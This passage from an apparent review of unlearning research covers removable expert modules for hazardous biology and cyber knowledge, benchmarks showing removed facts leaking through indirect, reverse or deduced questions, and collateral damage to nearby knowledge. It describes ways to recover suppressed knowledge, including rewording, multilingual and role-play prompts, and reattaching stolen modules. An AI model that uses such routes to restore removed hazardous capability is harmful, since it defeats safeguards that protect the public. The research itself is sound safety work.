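| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 51.2 |
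| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 35.7 |

Before the additional training, REX was about as effective as the best of nine unlearning methods. Afterwards, it had the lowest WMDP score in all six experiments. In biology, it scored 19.5 to 33.2 points below the best competitor, but the gap was only 1.5 points for Gemma 4 in cybersecurity. Authorized users also got most of the original knowledge. After the additional training, the versions with the experts scored 2.3 to 6.0 points below original models given the same training.

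As a control, the team deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2. The biology score stayed at about 79%, whereas deleting the new experts lowered it to 64.3%.

That 64.3% is the score before the RMU cleanup, and the cleanup accounts for much of the final result. Deleting the experts left Qwen3.5 with a biology score of 62.9%, and the cleanup lowered it to 32.4%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the new experts store the hazardous knowledge, because putting them back raises the score to 80.8%. But the model scored 62.9% without those experts before the cleanup, so a good deal of the knowledge was also in the original weights. The cleanup changes only three early layers, so restoring the experts may raise the score partly by letting hazardous text bypass those changes and reach knowledge stored in later layers.

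The scores after training also depend on who does the training. The developer trained the model with the experts attached, which let the experts absorb much of what it learned about the hazardous subject. People who download the public version don't have those experts. Jin and colleagues also gave the reduced models the same training without putting the experts back, and biology scores rose to 63.0% for Qwen3.5, 64.6% for Intern-S2 and 55.7% for Gemma 4. The first two scores are almost exactly what they were before the cleanup, so ordinary training seems to have undone the cleanup in those models and left only the effect of deleting the experts.

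Deleting the experts still helped, since the original models scored 71.5% to 81.0% on biology after the same cleanup and training. But the 42.8% for Qwen3.5 is the score of the model as its developer would publish it, and a user's own fine-tuning could raise it. The training data also left out life-science material, which an attacker would be sure to include. Jin and colleagues report no test of retraining on hazardous text.

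### The loss to neighboring subjects

The loss from REX extended beyond hazardous biology. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in MMLU scores between the original models and the reduced ones. Qwen3.5's accuracy on these subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on the other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Further training brought the biology and health score back only to 72.8%.

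Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on these ten subjects after only the RMU cleanup, compared with 68.2% for REX. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that RMU suppresses answers to the benchmark but leaves the surrounding knowledge in place, whereas deleting the experts removes both. If so, REX, the more durable method, also removed more knowledge. The forget set consisted of research papers at the level of a subfield, yet the public version lost much of the biology and medicine a student would expect it to know.

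Removing cybersecurity knowledge caused narrower losses. Qwen3.5's score on four computer science subjects fell from 81.8% to 58.5%, but those subjects make up only 3% of MMLU. Gemma 4 also fell from 71.4% to 53.6% on a test of grade-school mathematics, although it recovered to 69.9% after further training.

### Deciding what goes into the detachable part

A broad cut does less harm when the knowledge is separated instead of erased. Erasing all of virology takes it away from vaccine researchers too. If virology is in a separate module, vetted researchers can keep using it, and a developer who later decides that the cut was too broad can restore the module without training a new model. The developer can therefore put material it is unsure about in the module instead of leaving it in the public version.

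A developer can also use several modules instead of choosing a single level. Basic virology could be open to everyone, with one module for users who have proved their identity and another for certified laboratories. Roland and colleagues ran a harmless test with children's stories on different topics, increasing the number of modules from 4 to 20. The model stayed good at the topics it kept, although removal became slightly less complete. They also point to a method developed around the same time that isolates many individual facts, so a detachable part can be as narrow as a single fact.

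Someone still has to assign each text to a module, and the available categories may not match the risk. In the GRAM experiment, the cybersecurity module was trained on research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, because the paper archive groups them that way. A user without access to this module would also lose access to some knowledge of how ordinary networks work. Changing the boundary later would require another pretraining run. It should take less compute with REX, whose relocation stage used about 270 million tokens for biology in Qwen3.5.

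Better categories would require a lot of expert work. Wybitul notes that existing safety rules usually classify whole organisms or chemical compounds, and experts would have to break these down into separate pieces of knowledge and judge how often each one serves a harmless purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging example because it lists the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals. But Wybitul accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that are essential to harmless work. A developer would then have to leave those pieces in the public version or restrict ordinary science to vetted users.

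A model could also combine the knowledge left in the public version to reconstruct what was removed. A reader of the LessWrong post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can work out missing knowledge. Someone replied that it would, because a model that has to rebuild virology from documents in its prompt needs far more computation than one that already knows the subject, and a company that keeps its weights private could watch for such prompts.

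Vetting also has drawbacks. A system that links people's identities to their questions could enable surveillance, and researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access. Wybitul suggests approving these researchers manually. For an open-weight model, the developer would also have to keep the detachable part secret for as long as the public version remained in use. Anyone who stole the experts that REX removes could attach them to the published model to restore the full version.

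## Whether related concepts give the removed knowledge away

Narrow removal is safe only if nobody can work out the deleted knowledge from the related knowledge that remains. Sondej and Yang count it as a success when a model loses a fact about Paris but keeps one about Madrid, while Barez and colleagues expect models to rebuild missing knowledge from harmless facts like the one about Madrid. Experiments on harmless topics can show how often this happens and how.

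Someone can ask for a removed fact in other words, for example by using a synonym or by swapping the question and the answer. They can infer it from sibling facts that remain in the model. They can also describe the target by its place in a broader subject without naming it.

A better unlearning method could stop rewording and description, which work only if the fact is still somewhere in the model. But a model can infer a completely removed fact from other things it knows, so preventing inference means removing some of that knowledge too.

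### The Challenger disaster as a test case

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built SUITE, a benchmark that tests rewording and description in detail. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, the team listed 25 facts with a language model's help and checked the list by hand.

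One fact about the Challenger disaster is that the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The benchmark asks about it in three ways:

- A direct question names the topic: "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
- A reverse question supplies the detail and asks for the topic: "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- An indirect question leaves out the name and asks how far into its flight the disaster of January 1986 happened. The model has to work out which disaster this means before it can answer.

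Each question has 15 variants, ten of them paraphrases and five with a blank to fill in. A fact counts as forgotten only if another language model judges that none of the variants got the model to reveal it.

The benchmark also tests what the model should still know, using 16 tiers of questions ordered from closest to the target to most distant. The closest tier covers the parent concept, the space shuttle Challenger apart from the disaster, with questions such as what year it first flew. Later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia and its loss, then other accidents and space missions. The five most distant tiers are used for testing but not for training.

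Other questions test for superficial forgetting. Some have the same form as a forget-set question but are about something else, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters. Others use a word from the topic in a different sense, such as a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep, a part of the ocean floor.

### What direct questions miss

To see what a simpler benchmark would overlook, Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a reduced dataset with only direct questions about the disaster and retained questions on related topics. They compared RMU and Gradient Difference with four other methods. NPO (negative preference optimization) treats the forget-set answers as bad examples and makes them less likely than they were in the original model. PDU balances forgetting and retention as a constrained optimization problem. JensUn and their own JensUn++ train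 the model to refuse.

The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts that each model still revealed. The last column is for models trained on the full SUITE data.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question | Any question, full SUITE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
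| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient Difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

After RMU, direct questions recovered one of 25 facts. Adding indirect questions raised the total to 20, and reverse questions recovered all 25. A developer who tested only with direct questions would have concluded that RMU had worked.

RMU seems to have tied the damage to the shuttle's name. The team found that it disrupted answers whenever a question contained "Challenger" with a capital letter, but not when the word was in lower case. Indirect and reverse questions don't contain the name, so they avoid the disruption. The model also lost the parent concept, with accuracy on the rest of the shuttle's history falling from 44% to zero, even though it still gave details of the disaster when questions avoided the name.

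The reverse scores are less worrying than they look because someone who asks a reverse question already has the detail, which in a hazardous subject is usually what an attacker lacks. NASA also flew only a few shuttles, so a model could sometimes guess the answer. RMU's rise from 4% to 80% is more serious because the answer to an indirect question is the detail itself. NPO and PDU did much better on indirect questions, and most of their leakage came from reverse ones.

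It's also unclear how much of this applies to RMU's results on WMDP. Li and colleagues designed RMU for long texts about a field, whereas this experiment used short questions about one event.

### Training data that marks the boundary

The full SUITE training data adds reverse questions, paraphrases, questions about the parent concept, and the checks on form and vocabulary. For 25 forget-set facts, it includes 425 to 450 retained questions, which define much more precisely where forgetting should stop.

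Most methods improved greatly. The share of facts that at least one question could recover fell from 96% to 12% for NPO and from 92% to 36% for PDU. Gradient Difference also kept far more harmless knowledge. After it was applied, the model answered 45% of the retained questions, up from 24%, while the original model answered 51%. But NPO's retained score did not improve, and all 25 facts could still be recovered after RMU. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters at least as much as the choice of method.

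Part of the improvement comes from training on the full dataset's reverse questions, a type that also appears in the test. Reverse scores improved most. Indirect questions never appear in training, so they are a better test of whether forgetting carries over to new ways of asking. The share of facts recovered by direct or indirect questions fell from 28% to 12% for NPO, but only from 24% to 20% for PDU and from 80% to 68% for RMU.

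In a harder test, the team removed all four topics from the same model one after another. JensUn++ left 3% of the facts recoverable, compared with 14% for the next-best method and 95% for the original model. New attempts to get around the unlearning, including questions in French and Spanish and role-playing prompts, raised the recoverable share by at most two percentage points for any method. Knowledge of the parent concepts fell from 44% to 39% with JensUn++ and to between 17% and 31% with the other methods. On another model, Ministral-3-3B, even JensUn++ lowered knowledge of the parent concepts from 39% to 29%.

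JensUn++ trains the model to switch to a fixed refusal, even partway through a correct answer, and to match its original output on retained questions. A low score therefore shows that the fact is hard to elicit, but cannot establish that the information is gone from the weights.

### Questions that use the fact as a step

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduced UGBench, which tests 13 unlearning methods on knowledge that a deleted fact implies. Suppose a model should forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles. A test question might rephrase the original, use Charles's full name (Charles Philip Arthur George), or ask who William's father is. Other questions, called "one-hop", use the deleted fact as a step toward another fact, such as the birthday of Charles's son.

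The scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer, from 0 to 100. On real-world facts, a small model that had never trained on the forget set scored about 50. The 13 unlearning methods scored 82 to 97 on reversed questions and 82 to 99 on one-hop questions. On questions that used another name, all but one scored at least 85. The exception, which only prompts the model to act as if it had forgotten, scored 65.

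Wang, Jing and colleagues take this as evidence that unlearning removes only the exact wording it trains on, but some of their results don't support that. After unlearning with the methods they tested, Llama-2-7B still scored 87 to 100 on questions about Harry Potter in the original wording and 84 to 98 on paraphrases, so it had forgotten little in either form. The team had adjusted the methods to keep the models about equally useful, which may have made the unlearning too weak.

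A test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason in writing, shows a clearer difference between paraphrased questions and one-hop questions, which use the removed fact as a step. After treatment with each of eight removal methods, the model scored 56 to 63 on the original questions, 55 to 67 on paraphrases, and 72 to 76 on one-hop questions. Forgetting therefore carried over fairly well to new wording but much less to one-hop questions. The comparison doesn't include a model that never learned the facts, so one-hop answers may have been easier to guess.

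The team also looked inside models after unlearning with gradient ascent. In the middle layers, the first word of the correct answer still rose quickly toward the top of the list of likely next words. The models apparently still held the information, and unlearning had mainly changed whether it reached the output.

### Forgetting an entity and forgetting its attributes

A developer who wants to remove a person or an event from a model has to delete both the entity and its attributes. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) describe the entity as a node in a graph and its attributes as edges that connect it to other nodes. If the target is Harry Potter, removing the node should stop the model from answering "Harry Potter" when someone asks who defeated Voldemort, and removing the edges should stop it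 from answering "Hogwarts" when someone asks where Harry Potter studied. These correspond roughly to SUITE's reverse and direct questions.

The team's method has the model write its own forget set, made up of lists of facts about the target and descriptions of it, then unlearns both. In tests with 30 real people as targets, the two kinds of text had different effects. All figures are percentages of the questions that the original Mistral-7B had answered correctly.

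| What the model unlearned | Target's name | Target's attributes | Other people's names | Other people's attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed facts only | 80 | 24 | 84 | 96 |
| Descriptions only | 0 | 0 | 17 | 33 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 70 | 84 |

Unlearning only the listed facts removed most of the target person's attributes, but the model could still name the person from a description four times out of five. Unlearning only the descriptions removed everything about the target, along with most of the model's knowledge of other people. Unlearning both worked better than either alone, though the model still lost 30% of other people's names.

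A more complete list of facts also made the removal more precise. When the team prompted the model with specific types of relation, such as occupation or place of birth, the list covered 88% of the model's facts about the target instead of 38%. Accuracy on other people's attributes then rose from 84% to 89%, and on Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 70% to 86%. A developer who lists the target's facts carefully may therefore lose less related knowledge. But the method covers only facts that link two things directly, and Yamashita and colleagues leave procedures, which matter more for misuse, to later work.

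### Deducing a fact from its relatives

Suppose a model has truly lost the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. If it still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, anyone can work out the relationship, at least under a simple rule that treats a husband's children as his wife's. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use this kind of example to define "deep unlearning." Let $K$ be the facts the model knows, $R$ the rules of inference and $U$ the facts that unlearning removes. The target fact $k$ is deeply unlearned if

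$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R),$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of everything that follows from the remaining facts under the rules.

The team invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules about families. They trained four models on these facts, then had each one unlearn a single family fact at a time, 55 in all. There are usually several ways to block every deduction of a fact while removing no more than necessary. If $U^*$ is one of these minimal sets, the team measured success by

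$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

They also measured accuracy, the share of all facts outside the best-matching $U^*$ that the model still knew.

None of the four unlearning methods reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any of the models. The best accuracy with recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, so removing one fact also removed almost a quarter of the others. A recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard, because the target remains deducible until recall reaches 1. The lost facts were mostly those related to the target. When gradient ascent reached the recall threshold on the two Llama models, accuracy was about 0.6 on family facts and above 0.8 on biographical ones.

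Gradient ascent easily removed the target fact alone, with little damage. Blocking the deductions that recover it can require removing more than ten facts, and the methods were not given those facts as targets. They removed supporting facts only when the damage from removing the target happened to spread to them. The experiment shows that relying on this spread is inefficient, but a developer who identified the supporting facts might do better.

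Fewer strict rules connect real-world facts, but people can still draw likely conclusions from them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu et al., 2025) gives the example of removing from a model the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. The model may still retain the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

The team selected 200 facts that each of two models had learned from YAGO, a database built largely from Wikipedia. After applying unlearning to the models, they collected related facts that the model still identified as true, in chains of up to three. They gave only these facts to another language model, which rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the fact targeted for removal. Counting the supporting facts lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20% in most cases, and by more than 30% in over half of them. For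 instance, one method's score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.70 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 means complete forgetting. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little, because the method had barely worked to begin with.

When a model kept at least 80% of its answers about neighboring facts, it usually also kept most of the facts from which the removed one could be inferred. This is a problem for narrow removal, which aims to preserve the neighboring facts. The test measures what a capable outsider could infer from the model's answers, not whether the unlearned model would make the inference itself.

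### Choosing which supporting facts to cut

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried removing just enough supporting facts to stop a model from inferring the fact they wanted it to forget. In their example, that fact is that the Harry Potter characters Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The model can infer this from two other facts, that Arthur is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father, and deleting either one blocks this inference.

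Their method searches the model for such paths, checks that each one supports the target, and joins them into a graph. It then looks for the cheapest set of facts $C$ that interrupts every path:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

Here $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$. The method penalizes the loss of high-confidence facts more heavily, so it tends to remove low-confidence ones.

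The team chose 100 relationships from Harry Potter as targets and compared removing them alone, with every supporting fact it had found, and with the selected cut. The table shows the results with NPO plus training on a retain set. "Paths weakened" runs from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete success, and "neighbors unchanged" is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Model | Facts removed | Paths weakened | Neighbors unchanged |
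|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and selected cut | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and selected cut | 0.58 | 0.84 |

On Qwen3.5, the selected cut gave most of the protection of the broader removal and did much less damage, but on Gemma 4 it left many paths usable. The advantage was also smaller with some other unlearning methods. With gradient ascent on Qwen3.5, for example, the selected cut left 75% of neighboring answers unchanged, compared with 71% for removing every supporting fact.

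The approach depends on finding the paths. For Gemma 4, the search found 1,376 valid paths, while a reference graph the team built from the books yielded 2,794. On Qwen3.5, the average score for weakening paths fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, possibly because the search missed more paths for the added targets. A list of hazardous facts would probably contain many more than 200.

A developer might instead remove the general knowledge that connects the facts, such as the link between craters and volcanoes. This looks harder, since *GONE* (2026) reports that commonsense relations were much more difficult to unlearn from Llama-3-8B-Instruct than specific facts. Prompting the model to act as if it had forgotten the targeted knowledge was the most effective way to suppress the target answers, but it also disrupted answers to other conceptual questions.

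### What leakage means for each level

Leakage is most serious when the developer removes only a list of facts, because this deliberately leaves the sibling and parent concepts in the model. The developer has to test each item under other names and through indirect questions, and may also have to delete harmless facts from which the model could deduce it. Tests based on family relationships may overstate the problem for experimental findings, which are harder to deduce.

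Removing a subfield removes most of the target's sibling concepts too. Someone could still infer the removed knowledge from a neighboring subfield, such as virology from immunology, but none of these studies tested that. The removal technique also matters. Rewording a question can't recover a fact that filtering kept out of the training data, but it might recover an unlearned fact, which may still be in the weights.

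Removing a whole domain also removes the parent concept, so the missing knowledge could then be inferred only from other domains. The stricter Wikipedia filter had only a small benefit, which suggests that other domains add little, but that experiment did not test whether anyone could deduce particular facts.

A detachable module has the same weakness as a deletion of the same breadth, because the supporting facts stay in the public version.

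Nearly all of this evidence comes from harmless material: a shuttle accident, invented families, Harry Potter and facts from Wikipedia. Wang, Jing and colleagues also unlearned 50 biology samples from WMDP, but they report no results for implied questions about them. A test like SUITE on a hazardous subject would have to list the dangerous facts and indirect questions that lead to them, so it would be as unsafe to publish as a removal list.

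## What removal costs in harmless neighboring knowledge

Related knowledge that stays in a model can reveal a removed fact, but removal can also damage that related knowledge. Researchers largely agree that the damage is greatest in knowledge close to the target. They disagree about how far it spreads, and they have less evidence on whether removing more makes it worse. Simple mathematical models predict that the damage stays close to the deleted material, but tests on language models often show some damage in unrelated subjects too.

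### Why damage concentrates near the target

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyzes unlearning in two simple statistical models and proves that the harm to retained examples is concentrated near the deleted ones. Linear regression shows why. Such a model predicts $\theta \cdot x$ for an example $x$. Suppose a developer uses gradient ascent to unlearn an example $x_f$ with the correct answer $y_f$. One step of size $\eta$ changes the prediction for a retained example $x_q$ by

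$$\Delta \hat{y}_q = 2\eta\,(\theta \cdot x_f - y_f)\,(x_f \cdot x_q).$$

If the two examples have nothing in common, $x_f \cdot x_q$ is zero and the prediction stays the same. The more they overlap, the more the prediction changes. The Paris and Madrid facts overlap in a similar way in a language model. Language models reuse the same internal patterns across many subjects, so few pieces of knowledge are completely separate.

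*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) confirms the pattern in language models. After unlearning, answers changed most on the retained examples whose internal representations were closest to those of the forget set.

Some of this damage may be unavoidable. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) point out in *RippleBench* that if a model can rebuild a capability from harmless fragments, removing it completely requires removing those fragments too. Other damage is incidental, and a more precise method could avoid it. For example, an unlearning method might suppress knowledge of two researchers together because their names often appear in the same documents, even if their work is unrelated.

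### The ripple effect

Rinberg and colleagues call this spread of damage the "ripple effect" and measure it as a curve. Let $\theta$ be the original model, $\theta'$ the model after unlearning, and $U(\theta, c')$ the original model's accuracy on questions about a concept $c'$. For a removed concept $c$, the ripple effect at semantic distance $x$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' :\, d(c,\,c') = x}\big[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\,\big],$$

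where $d$ measures how far apart two concepts are in subject. In words, it is the average drop in accuracy over all concepts at that distance.

As an invented example, suppose a developer makes a model unlearn volcanoes and then tests six other topics:

| Distance from volcanoes | Topic | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Drop | Ripple effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lava | 90 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
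| 1 | Geysers | 80 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | Earthquakes | 85 | 75 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | Mountains | 90 | 84 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | Rivers | 80 | 78 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Deserts | 90 | 90 | 0 | 1 |

The ripple effect falls from 30 points to 8 and then to 1. A general test made up mostly of topics like rivers and deserts would show a loss of about one point and miss the damage to knowledge of lava and geysers. Researchers who report only MMLU scores could miss similar damage, because most MMLU subjects are far from the target.

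### How RippleBench works

To build a test for hazardous biology, Rinberg and colleagues started with the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify each question's main topic, which gave 584 seed topics. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 most similar articles in English Wikipedia. Claude then extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. Many articles are neighbors of several seed topics, so the benchmark has only 352,961 distinct questions.

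The team measured the distance between articles by cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two articles, and by rank, which is an article's position in the list of neighbors. For the influenza B virus, the ten nearest articles include other influenza viruses. Rhinoviruses appear between ranks 50 and 100, and herd immunity between 250 and 500. By rank 500, the list has reached unrelated articles, such as one on a database program.

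Neither measure is exact. In a crowded subject like influenza, the 400th-nearest topic may still be close to the target, while in a sparse subject the 50th may already be off-topic. The neighbors of the herbicide Agent Orange include an album of the same name and an article on blood oranges. To check the ranking, the team asked paid online workers which of two topics was closer to a seed topic. When one was among the ten nearest and the other was distant, 85–97% of answers agreed with the ranking, but agreement fell to chance when both were distant. The ranking is therefore meaningful for broad bands of distance but not for small differences in rank.

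### What the distance curves show

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using models that other researchers had published. The methods included RMU, Gradient Difference, Circuit Breakers, ELM and TAR. ELM trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, and TAR trains a model to withstand later fine-tuning.

All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the target, and the losses generally shrank with distance, but the pattern varied by method. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased. TAR and Gradient Difference caused steep losses near the target and substantial losses at every other distance. Circuit Breakers and PB&J, a method that removes chosen directions from the hidden states, left accuracy on distant topics close to the original model's. Earlier work tested the same unlearned models on MMLU and reported only minimal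 losses.

The curve seems to depend more on the method than on the model. The team repeated the tests on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B and found nearly identical curves for the same method. If this holds generally, a developer could use tests on a small model to learn how a method spreads damage before applying it to a large one. But the evidence is limited, because the additional tests covered ELM on all three models and RMU only on Zephyr, and none of the models has more than 34 billion parameters.

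The damage also depends on when unlearning stops. In a comparison of eight stages of each unlearning run, accuracy fell steadily with RMU, but with ELM it dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. Stopping ELM too early may therefore do more damage than letting it finish.

The correct answer is B or C in 82% of the questions. This could affect the size of the measured drops, because unlearning could change which letter a model favors when it doesn't know the answer. A model that always chose C would score 44%, while one that always chose A would score 10%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance doesn't affect comparisons because every model answers the same questions, but using the same questions doesn't correct for a change in which letter a model favors.

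### The questions next door

The models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the nearest neighboring topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. Even on the same topic, accuracy fell much less when questions were worded differently from those in WMDP.

This makes a low WMDP score hard to interpret. The gap shows that unlearned models keep much of the knowledge around each question, so a low score doesn't mean that a model has lost the whole hazardous subfield. It also doesn't mean that the model has lost the dangerous facts and little else, because the curves show losses on harmless topics well beyond the target, and a model that fails a WMDP question may still know the fact when the question is worded differently.

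The gap also weakens Li and colleagues' assumption that a model without the tested knowledge will lack the most dangerous knowledge too. Their private test doesn't resolve this, because its questions came from the same writing effort as the public ones and probably share their style and level of detail.

Rinberg and colleagues think current methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. That doesn't fully explain the result for RMU, which trains on research papers and never sees the WMDP questions. Another possibility is that the new questions are easier. Specialists wrote the WMDP questions, whereas the RippleBench questions test key facts from encyclopedia articles. The study with online workers found that the generated questions were about equally hard at every distance, but it didn't compare them with the WMDP questions. The gap is much smaller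 when the team plots accuracy against cosine similarity instead of rank, because rank exaggerates small differences between close neighbors.

A model can also fail a harmless question because the prompt mentions the removed subject in passing. *RA$^2$* (2026) reports that some unlearned models keep their MMLU scores but fail the same harmless tasks when the prompt also includes something close to the removed domain, such as a related name or citation. Such a model might solve a statistics problem correctly but fail it when the prompt cites a virology paper as the source of the data. RMU had a similar effect on questions that named the Challenger.

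### Damage that crosses into other domains

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested the same pattern on ordinary Wikipedia text. They sorted passages into ten subject clusters and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. After unlearning each set, they compared the model's performance on that set, on other passages from the same cluster, and on the nine other clusters. They did this with three unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

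Average damage fell with distance in all six combinations. The table gives the results for gradient ascent on Llama, where the team also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

| Text tested | Perplexity after unlearning, as a multiple of before | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
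| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same domain | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other domains | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Accuracy fell by 3.6 points in the same domain and by 2.9 points in the others, so the domain made little difference. The model still answered most questions about the forget set. Gradient ascent is a crude method, and this version had no retain loss to limit the damage. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, did less damage but had far less effect on the forget set, where perplexity rose by 5% to 65%.

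To compare runs that forget different amounts, Su and colleagues divide the damage to an evaluation set $e$ by the damage to the forget set $f$:

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log\big(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\big)}{\log\big(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\big)}$$

A value of 0 means that performance on the evaluation set does not drop, and 1 means that it drops as much as performance on the target. The formula gives about 0.78 for the same domain and 0.52 for the others, using the averages in the table.

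The team could predict much of this ratio before running any unlearning. For gradient ascent on Llama, a statistical model explained about 82% of the variation in $\rho$ for subjects it had not been trained on. The best predictors were measures of how the two sets of text were related, such as their similarity in meaning and vocabulary. A developer choosing between a broad and a narrow forget set could use a forecast like this to rule out the most damaging options, though this one covers text from only ten subjects.

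### Economics, law and physics

Li and colleagues had already found a simple version of the distance curve in 2024. On Zephyr-7B, an early form of RMU called CUT lowered accuracy on virology from 52.4% to 22.9%, but on college biology only from 65.3% to 64.6%. The larger Yi-34B lost more accuracy in neighboring subjects. Its college computer science score fell from 67% to 52%, and its computer security score from 84% to 46%.

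The WMDP paper's practice tests in economics, law and physics measure how well a method can remove one academic subject and spare a related one. A model should forget high-school economics but keep econometrics, which applies statistics to economic data; forget professional and international law but keep jurisprudence, the theory of law; and forget physics but keep mathematics. The forget sets are passages from openly licensed textbooks. Li and colleagues chose the three subjects partly because they seemed relatively separate from the rest of MMLU.

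Liu, Wang and colleagues later ran the same tests with RMU in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024). All scores are percentages for Zephyr-7B, and guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Removed subject | Its score, before and after | Related subject | Its score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUT | Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 |
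| CUT | Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 |
| CUT | Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 |
| RMU | Economics | 58.1 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 47.4 → 41.2 |
| RMU | Law | 45.0 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 74.1 → 37.0 |
| RMU | Physics | 41.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |

The original scores differ between the two papers, so the methods are best compared by their effect on related subjects. Both methods removed more than three-quarters of the advantage over guessing in jurisprudence, but much less in econometrics. In mathematics, Zephyr-7B lost more than half of its advantage over guessing after RMU. The drop looks small, at 5.4 points, because the model was never good at the subject.

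Jurisprudence may have suffered most because it is part of law. A general law textbook is likely to discuss legal theory, so the forget set probably contained some of what the model was supposed to keep. Mathematics, by contrast, is a tool used in physics, and the team had removed most equations and exercises from the textbooks. Sparing a subfield of the removed domain is therefore likely to be harder than sparing a different domain.

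Liu and colleagues avoided the losses by leaving the model's weights alone. A separate classifier decides whether a prompt concerns a removed subject. If it does, the system adds noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's words before they reach the model. Scores on economics, law and physics fell to between 20.6% and 24.5%, while scores on the three related subjects did not change. The classifier learned from synthetic examples, not the test questions, so it could evidently distinguish law from jurisprudence, and the hard part was changing the weights without harming jurisprudence. But the knowledge remains in the model, so this approach doesn't suit open-weight models.

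### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

Encryption can protect a patient's records or hide a crime. Removing the whole concept from a model would remove the harmless use too, so the harmless knowledge closest to the dangerous knowledge may be the same concept in a different context. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, test this with 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity, automation and social media. Each pair has a harmful use of a concept in the forget set and a harmless use of the same concept in the retain set.

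They first trained each model on both kinds of text, then applied one of four unlearning methods to the harmful half. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harm and for helpfulness. The main measure, contextual separation, is the difference between the two:

$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness on harmless questions} - \text{harm on harmful questions}$$

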